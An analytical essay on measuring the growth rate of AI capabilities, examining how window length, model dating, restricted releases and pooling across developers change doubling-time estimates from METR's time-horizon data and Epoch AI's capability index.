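| o3 | 16 April | 196 days |
| Grok 4 | 9 July | 188 days |
| GPT-5 | 7 August | 180 days |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November | 181 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November | 173 days |

The estimate fell by 18 days when o3 came out, and by eight days within a single week in November. New evidence should change an estimate, but people often update a trend because a surprising model has just appeared, and a surprisingly high score is more likely than an ordinary one to be too high by chance. Using only record-setting models makes this worse, because the series always ends on a record and leaves out a disappointing release a month later.

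The two traps can also occur together. An analyst who started in 2024, included Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, and stopped at o3 would have found a doubling time of 110 days. As of the same date, the record-setting models since March 2023 gave a doubling time of 196 days. Over two years, these rates imply 99-fold and 13-fold growth, respectively. Extending the faster series to Claude Opus 4.5 lengthens its doubling time to 126 days.

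Claude Opus 4.6 was a bigger surprise than o3 and much harder to measure. It came out in February 2026, two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR first estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, more than double its predecessor's. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. METR has few very long tasks, and researchers often had to estimate how long these take humans instead of measuring it.

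After METR added Opus 4.6, the newsletter *AGI Progress Journal* reported a new METR doubling time of 122.6 days since 2023, with an interval of 99.6 to 149.1 days. The newsletter listed a fall of 43 days, measured from the old TH1 estimate of 165.3 days. Measured from the TH1.1 estimate of 130.8 days, the fall is only eight days. Most of the apparent acceleration came from the change of task set, which happened before Opus 4.6 existed.

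The newsletter's author also fitted a trend to the last six months alone and got a doubling time of 45.5 days. Extending that trend for two years from a 12-hour horizon gives tasks that would take a person about four centuries of full-time work. The fit is questionable because it gives a great deal of weight to one model, whose interval is more than three doublings wide. Eleven days after adding Opus 4.6, METR also corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements.

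The latest point in the series is also becoming the least reliable. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. METR has since introduced the TH2 task set, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes capabilities as getting harder to measure.

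### How long should the window be?

The main argument for a short window is that older models were developed differently. Epoch AI notes that growth sped up around the time that labs introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Labs were also putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. If these changes raised the rate of progress, GPT-2 and GPT-3 are of little use for estimating the current rate.

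The oldest scores also measure something different from the newest. Kwa and colleagues report that models from before 2023 scored zero on everything except 66 single-step tasks that take a person one to 30 seconds each. GPT-2 could not take in enough text to work with METR's scaffold, so the researchers entered zeros for it on the longer tasks. They considered this reasonable because the much more capable GPT-3 also scored zero on them. A trend line from 2019 to 2025 therefore connects models answering quick questions to models doing hours of programming.

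Against this, a short window contains few models, and their dates are close together. The standard error of the slope, a measure of how far random scatter is likely to move it, is

SE(b) = s / √Sxx

where s is the typical vertical distance of the models from the line. If n models are spread evenly over a window of L days, Sxx is roughly nL²/12. Halving the window halves L and, if models come out at a steady rate, also halves n. Sxx then falls to an eighth of its former value, and the standard error becomes about 2.8 times as large. Testing more models can make up for this only at great expense. An evaluator would need four times as many models in the half-length window as there were in the full one.

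The record-setters in the TH1 table show the effect:

| Window | Models | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to November 2025 | 13 | 173 days | 152–200 |
| June 2024 to November 2025 | 11 | 140 days | 123–163 |
| February to November 2025 | 7 | 150 days | 103–276 |

These intervals are calculated from the scatter of the points around each line, assuming that each model's deviation is independent. They are not comparable with METR's intervals, which come from resampling tasks. The middle window has a narrow interval because its 11 models happen to lie close to a straight line. Cutting the window to ten months widens the interval enough to include METR's TH1.1 estimates of 131 days for models since 2023 and 196 days for models since 2019.

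The 2025 window also depends heavily on its last model. Without Claude Opus 4.5, the estimated doubling time is 187 days instead of 150. An analyst using only 2025 models would have reported growth slower than the 173-day trend on 23 November and faster than it the next day. In August 2025, Greenblatt estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for that year, which is also well within the interval. The 2025 models give a slower rate than the models since June 2024, so shortening the window doesn't always make growth look faster.

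Kwa and colleagues ran into the same problem when they developed the time horizon. Their early work covered nine models from 2023 and 2024, only two of them from 2023. The horizon doubled about every six months across all nine, with very wide error bars, and about every three months across the 2024 models alone. They decided that a forecast from such data would not be robust. To include older models, they wrote the 66 short tasks and used them to measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. In the original version of their paper, the longer series had a doubling time of 212 days, with an interval of 171 to 249. Without the short tasks, the models since 2023 had a doubling time of 191 days. The researchers took the agreement between these figures as a sign that the long-run trend was real.

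That was a reasonable conclusion in March 2025, but the agreement has since weakened. The TH1.1 estimate for models since 2023 is 131 days, and its interval excludes the 196 days for the whole period. A long window gives a precise estimate of the average rate, but that average is a poor guide to the current rate if growth has changed speed. GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 both lie about 0.6 doublings above the 173-day line since March 2023, while every record-setting model from 2024 lies below it. Accelerating growth would produce this pattern, but so might scores that were high by chance at each end. Distinguishing the two explanations requires a test for a change of slope.

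Starting in 2023 looks like a sensible compromise, since it leaves out the models that METR could measure only on very short tasks and still covers almost three years. But the two GPT-4 versions from 2023 account for 59% of Sxx (the sum of squared deviations of release dates from their mean) in the record-setter series. Errors in their scores can therefore affect the estimated growth rate more than similar errors in the 11 later scores.

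## Which date should a model carry?

GPT-4 comes so early in the series that its date affects the growth estimate as much as its score does. OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023, but the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives August 2022 as the month it finished training. Moving GPT-4 to mid-August 2022, while leaving the other 12 record-setters since March 2023 at their release dates, lengthens the doubling time from 173 days to 203 and lowers growth from 4.3-fold to 3.5-fold a year.

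Dating all 13 models seven months earlier leaves the doubling time at 173 days, because the whole line shifts left and its slope stays the same. Errors arise when a table mixes different kinds of date, or when the gap between two kinds changes over the years.

### Six possible dates

| Date | Question it suits |
|---|---|
| End of training | How fast are laboratories getting better at building models? |
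| First internal use | What can a laboratory's own staff do with AI? |
| Announcement | What does the outside world know to be possible? |
| Limited preview | What can a developer's chosen partners do? |
| General release | What can anyone use? |
| Release of the tested version | When did a model with this score become available? |

The announcement date, which Kwa and colleagues used, is nearly always on record. It is often also the general release date, so for many models the choice between the two makes no difference.

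Developers rarely publish the date a model finished training. OpenAI did say that GPT-4 finished in August 2022, but even that date is ambiguous. OpenAI describes two stages of training, first predicting the next word in internet text and then fine-tuning on human preferences, and doesn't specify which stage ended in August. It also kept improving the model until release. The GPT-4 that METR tested was therefore probably somewhat better than the August version, and the 203-day estimate pairs the August date with a model that had several more months of work.

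### When the lag changes

The effect of a lag between training and release is easy to work out. Write s for the date on which a model finishes training and r for its release date, and suppose that the logarithm of the time horizon, y, rises steadily with s:

y = a + b × s

If every model comes out L days after training, then r = s + L, and

y = (a − b × L) + b × r

The starting level is lower but the slope is still b. Now suppose that the lag itself changes by a fraction λ of the elapsed training time, so that the lag is L + λs. Then r = L + (1 + λ)s, and the slope by release date becomes

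b / (1 + λ)

When lags are shrinking, λ is negative and growth looks faster by release date than by training date. If two models finish training 36 months apart, and the first is released after seven months and the second after one, their releases are 30 months apart. λ is then −6/36, or −1/6, and growth looks 20% faster because 36 months of progress appears to take 30. A true doubling time of 180 days would appear to be 150 days.

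This kind of speed-up has to end, because a lag of one month can shrink by at most one more month. An analyst who extends the faster line for another three years assumes that the next models will come out before their training is finished. A growing lag makes growth look slower instead. If the lag rose from one month to four over a year of training time, λ would be 0.25 and growth by release date would look 20% slower than growth by training date.

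For the TH1 record-setters, using release dates instead of training dates could cause a fairly large error in the doubling time, which is 173 days by release date. GPT-4 was released about seven months after it finished training. If the later record-setters had the same lag, the doubling time by training date is also 173 days. If the lag shrank steadily to one month for Claude Opus 4.5, the last of them, it is about 204 days. Anthropic has not published when Claude Opus 4.5 finished training, so we can't tell which figure is closer.

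Lags that vary at random flatten the line, even if they are no longer or shorter on average than before. Random delays spread the models out along the date axis without making them any more capable. The latest points on the plot include more than their share of models that developers held back, whose ability belongs to an earlier date. The earliest points include more than their share of models that developers rushed out. The late end of the line is then too low and the early end too high. If V is the variance of the training dates and U the variance of the lags, and the two are unrelated, the expected slope by release date is roughly

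b × V / (V + U)

The release dates of the 13 record-setters have a standard deviation of 280 days. If the random lags between training and release had a standard deviation of 60 days, the slope would be about 5% too low, and a true doubling time of 165 days would look like 173. The same lags would bias the slope much more over a short window. If models finished training at an even rate over a single year, their training dates would have a standard deviation of only 105 days, and the slope would be about a quarter too low. Fitting only record-setters reduces this bias somewhat, because rivals often overtake a model whose developer delays it for long, which keeps it out of the fit.

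### METR's dates and Epoch AI's dates

The two best-known copies of the TH1 data don't carry the same dates. *AI Doubling Rate*, a course page, reprints METR's table with exact dates for 31 models. They match Epoch AI's dates for 26 of these and differ for five:

| Model | METR's date | Epoch AI's date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14 February 2019 | 5 November 2019 |
| GPT-3.5 | 15 March 2022 | 18 September 2023 |
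| Claude 3 Opus | 4 March 2024 | 29 February 2024 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 20 November 2024 |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 17 December 2024 |

Either February or November 2019 is a reasonable date for GPT-2. OpenAI announced the model in February but at first released only smaller versions, holding back the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, until November. The February date is better for estimating what OpenAI could build, and the November date is better for estimating what outsiders could use.

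The dates for GPT-3.5 differ because METR tested a substitute. OpenAI no longer offered the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 by the time METR ran its tests, so Kwa and colleagues used the closest models still available, davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. They gave each substitute the original model's date because OpenAI advertised the performance as equivalent. Epoch AI's table also gives davinci-002, which OpenAI released in August 2023, GPT-3's date of May 2020, but it gives gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct its own date of September 2023. Epoch AI's ECI table dates GPT-3.5 to March 2022.

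The date given to GPT-3.5 has a large effect on a fit of all models. With GPT-3.5 dated to September 2023, the 31 models (GPT-3.5 and those from GPT-4 onwards) give the doubling time of 143 days found earlier. With it dated to March 2022, the same models and scores give 166 days. METR's date of March 2022 is the better choice here, provided OpenAI's claim of equivalence is roughly right, because the 2023 model then replaced an older one that already had a horizon of about 36 seconds.

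For record-setters, the dates also affect which models are in the fit. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o set records under METR's dates but not under Epoch AI's. METR's dates give exactly the 17 record-setters that METR counts, which confirms that GPT-4o was the missing model. Applying both sets of dates to Epoch AI's copy of the horizons isolates the effect of the dates:

| Record-setters | Epoch AI's dates | METR's dates |
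|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 188 days | 196 days |
| Since March 2023 | 173 days | 166 days |

METR's dates make long-run growth look slower and recent growth look faster. The gap between the long-run and recent doubling times doubles from 15 days to 30, so an analyst using METR's dates would see stronger signs of acceleration. Most of the change in the long-run figure comes from GPT-2. Changing only GPT-2's date to February 2019 raises the long-run doubling time from 188 days to 201, and adding GPT-3.5 as a record-setter then lowers it to 196. These early dates also affect the long-run TH1.1 estimate, for which METR reused the old scores.

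### A date and a score from different versions

Developers often update a model without changing its name. Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024 and opened a public preview on 9 April (Willison, 2024). The ECI table that Epoch AI used for its analysis of models up to December 2025 has a single entry for Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a score of 132.3 and a date of 24 May. Epoch AI's table from September 2026 lists two versions, one from May 2024 with a score of 127.2 and one from September 2024 with a score of 132.7. The earlier table probably paired a May date with a score close to the September version's.

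The choice of date decides which other models count as record-setters. The following growth rates come from the earlier table, using record-setters from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro:

| Date given to the score of 132.3 | Record-setters | ECI growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February 2024 (announcement) | 10 | 10.6 points |
| 24 May 2024 (earlier table) | 13 | 12.7 points |
| 24 September 2024 (later version) | 13 | 12.9 points |

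With the February date, Gemini 1.5 Pro holds the record before Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o come out, so all three drop out of the fit. They have low scores and early dates, so removing them raises the left end of the line and makes the slope gentler. With the September date, Gemini 1.5 Pro drops out because OpenAI's o1-mini had beaten its score 12 days earlier, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet becomes a record-setter instead.

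The announcement date is the worst of the three for this score, since it assigns a February date to a model that Google released in September. METR's entry for GPT-4o has the same flaw, because it gives a May date to a version from November. The harm is smaller there because the May and November versions of GPT-4o are only 0.6 points apart in Epoch AI's September 2026 table, while the two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro are 5.5 points apart. Where versions differ as much as Gemini's, the safest rule is to use the release date of the version that the evaluator tested.

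Dating a model needs some care when evaluators get it early. METR received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 (a saved copy from before the final version) a week before OpenAI released the model. A score from such a copy may understate the released model's capability.

The date on which a score appears determines which models an analyst has at any given time, though it doesn't belong on the horizontal axis. METR typically takes at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and the wait is often much longer. Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November 2025 and joined METR's list on 3 February 2026. DeepSeek-V3 took six months. The most recent part of a trend is therefore usually missing some models, and the models that METR tests quickly are not a random selection.

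### Models that the public cannot use

Restricted releases made the choice of date harder in 2026. Anthropic gave its own staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February. It announced the model on 7 April, the date on its *System Card* (2026), which describes the model as Anthropic's most capable to date. Only selected partners could use it. Epoch AI dates the public release of Claude Fable 5 to 9 June. Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one new model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacks these safeguards and is open only to a small number of trusted partners.

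According to *Behold Mythos!*, the two 2026 models are updates of Mythos Preview, whose distribution was always strictly limited. Mythos Preview therefore has dates for internal use, announcement and limited preview, but none for general release. Fable 5 has a general release date, 9 June, but that date doesn't apply to every ability. In particular, it doesn't mark when the full model's cybersecurity skills became available to the public.

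With models this close together, the choice of date can change a short-run growth rate several times over. Claude Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February with a horizon of about 12 hours, and the early version of Mythos Preview has an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours, an increase of at least 0.42 doublings. Mythos Preview was announced 61 days after Opus 4.6 came out, which gives a doubling time of at most 146 days. Its first internal use came only 19 days after Opus 4.6 came out, which gives a doubling time of at most 46 days. The second calculation is unfair because it compares a public release with a first internal use, and Opus 4.6 must also have existed inside Anthropic before February. Even with matching dates, two models are too few to establish a trend, but forum discussions of Mythos in April included comparisons of this kind.

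METR describes its list as covering public models, yet it includes Mythos Preview, so "public" there seems to mean announced rather than available to everyone. Epoch AI's September 2026 table omits Mythos Preview and lists Fable 5 as the June record-setter. The omission probably matters little for the ECI's growth rate. If Mythos Preview had entered the table on 7 April with the same score as Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5 would no longer have set records, and growth since September 2024 would rise only from 14.2 to 14.3 points a year. Unlike GPT-4 in the TH1 series, Mythos Preview has several other record-setters close to it in time.

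Developers withheld strong models before Mythos. The first three record-setters in Epoch AI's longer ECI series, from December 2021 and January 2022, are Gopher, GLaM and Megatron-Turing NLG, and the table lists all three as unreleased. *Claude Mythos*, by the blogger thezvi, nevertheless calls Mythos the first model other than GPT-2 that its developer did not at first release to the public at all. The ECI series therefore starts with unreleased models and continues mostly with models that customers could use. An analyst can avoid this mixture by fitting two lines, one for generally available models and one that adds restricted and unreleased models at their announcement dates.

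Neither line measures the pace inside the laboratories, because there is too little public information about current lags. GPT-4's seven months run from the end of training to release. The six weeks for Mythos Preview run from the first internal use of an early version to the announcement, and training may have continued during that time. Because these are different intervals, the difference of about 80% between them does not show that lags have shrunk by that much. If release means access for everyone, the wait for a model of this class was at least 15 weeks, from 24 February to the launch of Fable 5. Faster testing would shorten lags and restricted access would lengthen them, so for 2026 even the sign of λ is uncertain.

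## Does it matter whose models are included?

Most of the growth rates so far come from a pooled frontier, which takes the best model from any developer at each date, but an analyst can instead follow a single laboratory's models. The two approaches roughly agree in the TH1 table, where time horizons since early 2024 have doubled about every 129 days for OpenAI's models, 133 days for Anthropic's and 140 days for the pooled frontier. The choice matters much more for 2026. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has nearly doubled, Google reports no significant acceleration in its own research, and METR's estimate using all developers' models falls in between.

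### How the record passes between firms

Eleven models set TH1 records between June 2024 and November 2025. Five came from OpenAI, five from Anthropic and one from xAI. After the first, all but one of these models beat a record held by a different firm. The exception was GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which beat GPT-5, another OpenAI model.

This alternation makes the pooled series smoother than any single firm's. The pooled record rose by an average of 0.4 doublings every 52 days. Each firm's best horizon rose in steps about twice as large, averaging 0.8 doublings every 91 days for Anthropic and every 149 days for OpenAI. OpenAI's best horizon did not change for ten months after November 2023, and then o1-preview raised it by 1.4 doublings. The pooled record rose by only 0.25 doublings that day, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already raised it most of the way to o1-preview's level in June.

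A firm can make a large jump without raising the record across all firms. In September 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 53 on Artificial Analysis' general index, according to the benchmarking firm's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Google's previous model outside its cheaper Flash line had come out more than seven months earlier and scored 23 points lower. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had already scored 53, so the record did not change. Google's progress also looks smoother when the Flash models are included, because Argon scored only 12 points higher than Gemini 3.8 Flash.

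The pooled record can also speed up when no firm does. Suppose firm A doubles its horizon every 180 days, and firm B starts two doublings behind but doubles every 120 days. B gains 1/120 − 1/180 = 1/360 of a doubling per day, so it catches up after 720 days. The pooled record doubles every 180 days until then and every 120 days afterwards. An analyst who looked only at the record would find a 50% acceleration and might look for a technical breakthrough to explain it, although neither firm sped up.

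Revenue figures show a similar effect. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose. This change in growth rate is gradual, unlike the change in a record, which happens on the day one firm overtakes another.

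The firm that contributes most to the pooled record depends on the measure. On the ECI, OpenAI set six of the seven records between September 2024 and October 2025, and Anthropic set none between March 2024 and the end of 2025. Over that period, the pooled ECI trend is close to OpenAI's own trend, while the TH1 trend reflects Anthropic's models as much as OpenAI's.

### The TH1 table by developer

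The doubling times below are new calculations from Epoch AI's copy of the TH1 table. They use all of each developer's models from March 2023 onwards, except GPT-3.5, whose date is in doubt.

| Models | Number | First model | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 | March 2023 | 178 days |
| OpenAI since February 2024 | 9 | April 2024 | 129 days |
| Anthropic | 9 | February 2024 | 133 days |
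| Chinese developers | 7 | June 2024 | 113 days |
| All developers since February 2024 | 27 | February 2024 | 123 days |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models improved at the same rate when both series start in February 2024. Over the full series, Anthropic appears to have improved about a third faster, because it has no TH1 model before Claude 3 Opus and its series misses the slow growth of 2023.

The remaining four-day difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. Based on the scatter of the points around each line, the 95% interval for the doubling time is 86 to 251 days for OpenAI since February 2024 and 115 to 158 days for Anthropic. OpenAI's interval is so wide largely because some of its models were much weaker than earlier ones. GPT-4o and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b both had less than half the horizon of the best model OpenAI had already released. If the fits include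 only models that beat their own developer's previous best, the doubling time is 146 days for OpenAI and 132 for Anthropic. The doubling time for the pooled record is between these, at 140 days.

Chinese developers have the fastest growth in the table, but they started from a low level. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B had a horizon of just over two minutes in June 2024. Alibaba's next model, in September, was 2.1 doublings below the record. DeepSeek-R1 was only 0.5 doublings below it in January 2025, but Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was 1.3 doublings below it in November. The ECI shows the same pattern, with the last three models about 7, 3 and 5 points below the record. Chinese developers therefore narrowed the gap quickly over a few months, but it then widened again. A straight line represents this uneven progress as steady, rapid growth. Extending the line would soon put Chinese models above the record,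 even though the gap was wider at the end of 2025 than at the beginning.

The Chinese line also combines models from three companies, and the two low scores at the start are both Alibaba's. Without Alibaba's models, the doubling time rises from 113 days to 229. DeepSeek's four models alone give 284 days, but four models over five months are too few to establish a trend. Most of the catching up also happened at task lengths between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are barely harder for AI, so the gain in ability was probably smaller than the gain in minutes.

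### Models that nobody measured

OpenAI accounts for 15 of the 33 models in TH1, Anthropic for nine and Chinese developers for seven. Google and xAI have one each, and Meta and the French company Mistral have none. Google's small share could matter, because its models set three of the 13 ECI records from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro. METR later added Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro to TH1.1.

The best-known models missing from TH1.1 are Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, which METR had not measured as of May 2026. Kinniment and colleagues have since assessed public models with newer tasks, and a model missing from TH1.1 may be included in TH2.

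Leaving out a model from the middle of a series usually has little effect on the estimated doubling time. If METR had never tested o3, then o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 would have set records in its place, and the doubling time for record-setters since March 2023 would still be 173 days. Gaps near the ends matter more, for the same reason that scores near the ends matter more. Without the original GPT-4, the series would start in November 2023 and the doubling time would be 152 days.

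Leaving out models at random adds noise to the slope but doesn't bias it. The slope is biased when a model's chance of being left out depends on both its date and its score. If evaluators miss the best model throughout the series, the slope hardly changes because the shortfall is roughly constant, but if they miss it only at the end, the slope is too shallow. For example, if all five TH1 records since July 2025 were half a doubling below the true record, a true doubling time of 156 days would be estimated as 173 days.

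METR does not choose models at random, and its focus on autonomy risks favours strong ones. To test an open-weight model, it needs a hosting company that runs the model correctly and doesn't keep the data from METR's private tasks. METR says it publishes every estimate for a public model that it can stand behind, so it does not hold back scores because they are disappointing. But the strongest models are the hardest to measure, and if METR leaves them out because it can't stand behind their estimates, recent growth will look too slow.

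Leaving out the same model can affect one trend line and not another. Claude Mythos Preview was already on METR's list with a horizon of at least 16 hours, so leaving out a weaker model released after it does not affect a line through record-setters. A line through generally available models excludes Mythos Preview, so GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 might well have set a record there, and leaving them out could change the line. In a line through all models, leaving out a recent model that falls below the trend makes growth look too fast.

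### Anthropic's doubling and Google's steady index

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the strongest evidence on a single laboratory. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main public evidence was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analysis choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

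When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4, which is outside the interval for Anthropic's models alone. As with the time horizons, the interval doesn't account for uncertainty about which models to include. METR offered two explanations for the drop. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 probably exaggerates the speed-up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case pooling combines scores that aren't quite comparable.

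Much of the drop would occur even if every score were right, because the two ratios have different baselines. In Epoch AI's ECI table, Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year between February 2024 and October 2025, while the pooled record rose by about 16. A new rate 1.9 times Anthropic's old rate would be only about 1.5 times the pooled rate. This is a rough check, since AECI and the public ECI use different benchmarks.

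The public ECI record rose 20 points in a year, from 154 with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to 174 with Claude Fable 5.2, which is about a quarter faster than the earlier pooled rate. This speedup is closer to METR's pooled ratio than to the one for Anthropic, but it depends on two models, and Epoch AI revised its method in between.

In a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist argues that the ECI frontier's 2024 speed-up was OpenAI's, and that Anthropic sped up only in late 2025. On this account, each firm roughly doubled its pace once, and the frontier never reached four times its original pace. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speed-up may be the same gain from reasoning models and reinforcement learning that OpenAI had earlier.

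Epoch AI's table fits the first part of this account. OpenAI's best ECI score rose by 3 points in the 17 months after GPT-4 and by 23 points in the following 16 months. Anthropic's best score rose more steadily, by about 12 points a year up to October 2024 and about 15 a year from then until November 2025. The table ends too early to test the claim about Anthropic's later speed-up, and it cannot show what caused either company's speed-up.

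METR explains Anthropic's speed-up differently. It attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI doing research work, although it thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR wrote that much of the redacted material was open to several interpretations. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

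The choice of models also matters within Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a single jump at Mythos, with no change of pace before or after it, could explain the results for the public models alone. Adding recent internal models makes that explanation much harder to defend, and Mowshowitz reports that it raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay fitted separate lines and found that the smaller Opus models were gaining 34.8 points a year and the Mythos models 27 to 29. If both trends continued, the Opus line would soon cross the Mythos line, so at least one of these rates is probably temporary. dprkay suggests that the Opus models may be catching up by learning from Mythos.

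Some of Anthropic's gain may also be specific to its own tests or to the computing power it used. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, suggests that Anthropic may optimize more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores compared with Epoch AI's. It also suggests that Anthropic may have put an unusual amount of computing power into Mythos, in which case growth could slow again afterwards. METR's later assessment is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which counts against computing power as an explanation for the whole year.

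Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), by contrast, found no significant end-to-end acceleration in AI research. It also found that AI has automated some parts of the work but that people remain involved. Decrypt reported in October 2026, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, that Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google credited to more computing power and organizational investment.

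These findings are compatible because they describe different firms, measured on different indices. Anthropic could have doubled its pace while Google's stayed the same, and a pooled estimate would then fall between the two. The findings would conflict only if all leading laboratories had to improve at the same rate, and the evidence for 2026 gives little reason to assume that. Google's view may also have changed since October. The News International reported in November that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, called the use of AI to help build new models a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

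Models that score above the trend are weak evidence for either a one-off gain or faster growth. Google treated Argon as a one-off gain from extra resources, but a single high score could also be the start of a faster trend. OpenAI's models began improving faster at predicting text around March 2026, but this may be a one-off gain. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up this part of training for two years, then got the benefits of two years of delayed research all at once. gw presents this as the default explanation, not as established fact. If gw is right, OpenAI's rapid improvement in 2026 is partly catch-up after a flat period and shouldn't be extrapolated far.

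The choice between 1.9 and 1.4 matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Crossing it requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence. An estimate of 1.9 is close to the threshold and 1.4 is well short of it, so the conclusion depends partly on whether the baseline is Anthropic's own past or the industry's.

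### Pooled, separate or a shared slope

Pooling models from all laboratories is the right choice for estimating when any laboratory will first reach a given capability. The pooled estimate also depends less on one firm's release schedule. Removing all of Anthropic's models from the TH1 record series since March 2023 lengthens the doubling time only from 173 days to 183, and removing xAI's Grok 4 leaves it unchanged. Removing OpenAI's models shortens it to 132 days, but mainly because the series then starts in February 2024.

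Separate trends for each firm are better for questions about causes. If Anthropic's researchers start using a powerful internal model, the effect should appear first in Anthropic's series. A pooled record could hide that effect, or show a false speed-up when a different firm takes the lead. But each firm has few data points, and OpenAI's interval of 86 to 251 days is too wide to detect even a fairly large difference between firms.

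A compromise is to fit parallel lines, as for groups of large and small models, with one starting level per laboratory and a shared growth rate:

log2(horizon) = a_lab + b × date

Here a_lab is the starting level for one laboratory and b is the common slope. To calculate b, the analyst subtracts each laboratory's average date and average log2 horizon from the values for its models, then fits one line to all the differences.

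Fitting the 27 TH1 models since February 2024 with a shared slope but a separate level for each laboratory gives a doubling time of 132 days (95% interval 111 to 163). A single line without this adjustment gives 123 days, because the switch from Alibaba to DeepSeek and Moonshot makes the whole group's growth look faster. Allowing each laboratory its own slope as well reduces the squared scatter by only about 5%, so these data give no good reason to prefer separate slopes.

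The shared-slope estimate depends almost entirely on two firms. Anthropic contributes about 56% of the weight and OpenAI about 41%, leaving 3% for Alibaba and DeepSeek. Google, xAI and Moonshot have no influence on the slope, b, because each has only one model, and a single point fits any slope once it has its own starting level. The method also assumes that the laboratories improve at the same pace. That was reasonable for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and 2025, but if METR and Google are both right about the following year, a shared slope would describe neither Anthropic nor Google.

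## Did growth speed up in 2024, or does the answer depend on the sample?

A single straight line gives only the average growth rate over its window, so Epoch AI fitted two lines to the record ECI scores up to December 2025 to see whether growth changed speed. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. Other samples of models also show faster growth since late 2024 than in the year or so before. But the choice of models heavily affects the estimated date and size of the change, and whether it seems to be a lasting change of pace or partly a one-off jump.

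### Fitting two joined lines

Epoch AI took the 17 record-setters from its set of 149 models and fitted

score = a + b₁ × min(t − τ, 0) + b₂ × max(t − τ, 0)

Here t is a model's date and τ is the breakpoint. The slope is b₁ before τ and b₂ after it. At τ both terms are zero, so the two lines meet at height a. Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates for τ, ran a least-squares fit for each and kept the date with the smallest sum of squared errors (RSS).

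Two lines never fit worse than one, so Epoch AI compared them using AIC and BIC, two scores that penalize every extra number in the fit:

AIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + k × ln(n)

There are n = 17 points. A single line has k = 2 fitted numbers, and the joined lines have four: a level, two slopes and the break date. Lower scores are better.

| | One line | Two joined lines |
|---|---|---|
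| AIC | 48.8 | 43.6 |
| BIC | 50.4 | 47.0 |

Epoch AI converts the BIC difference into a Bayes factor of 5.7, meaning that the data are 5.7 times as likely under two lines as under one. The probability of a break also depends on how likely one thought it was beforehand. One commenter on a similar analysis, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, suggests starting from subjective odds, such as 4 to 1 in favour of a single line. A factor of 5.7 would turn those odds into 1.4 to 1 in favour of a break, or a probability of 59%. Someone who started at even odds would end at 85%.

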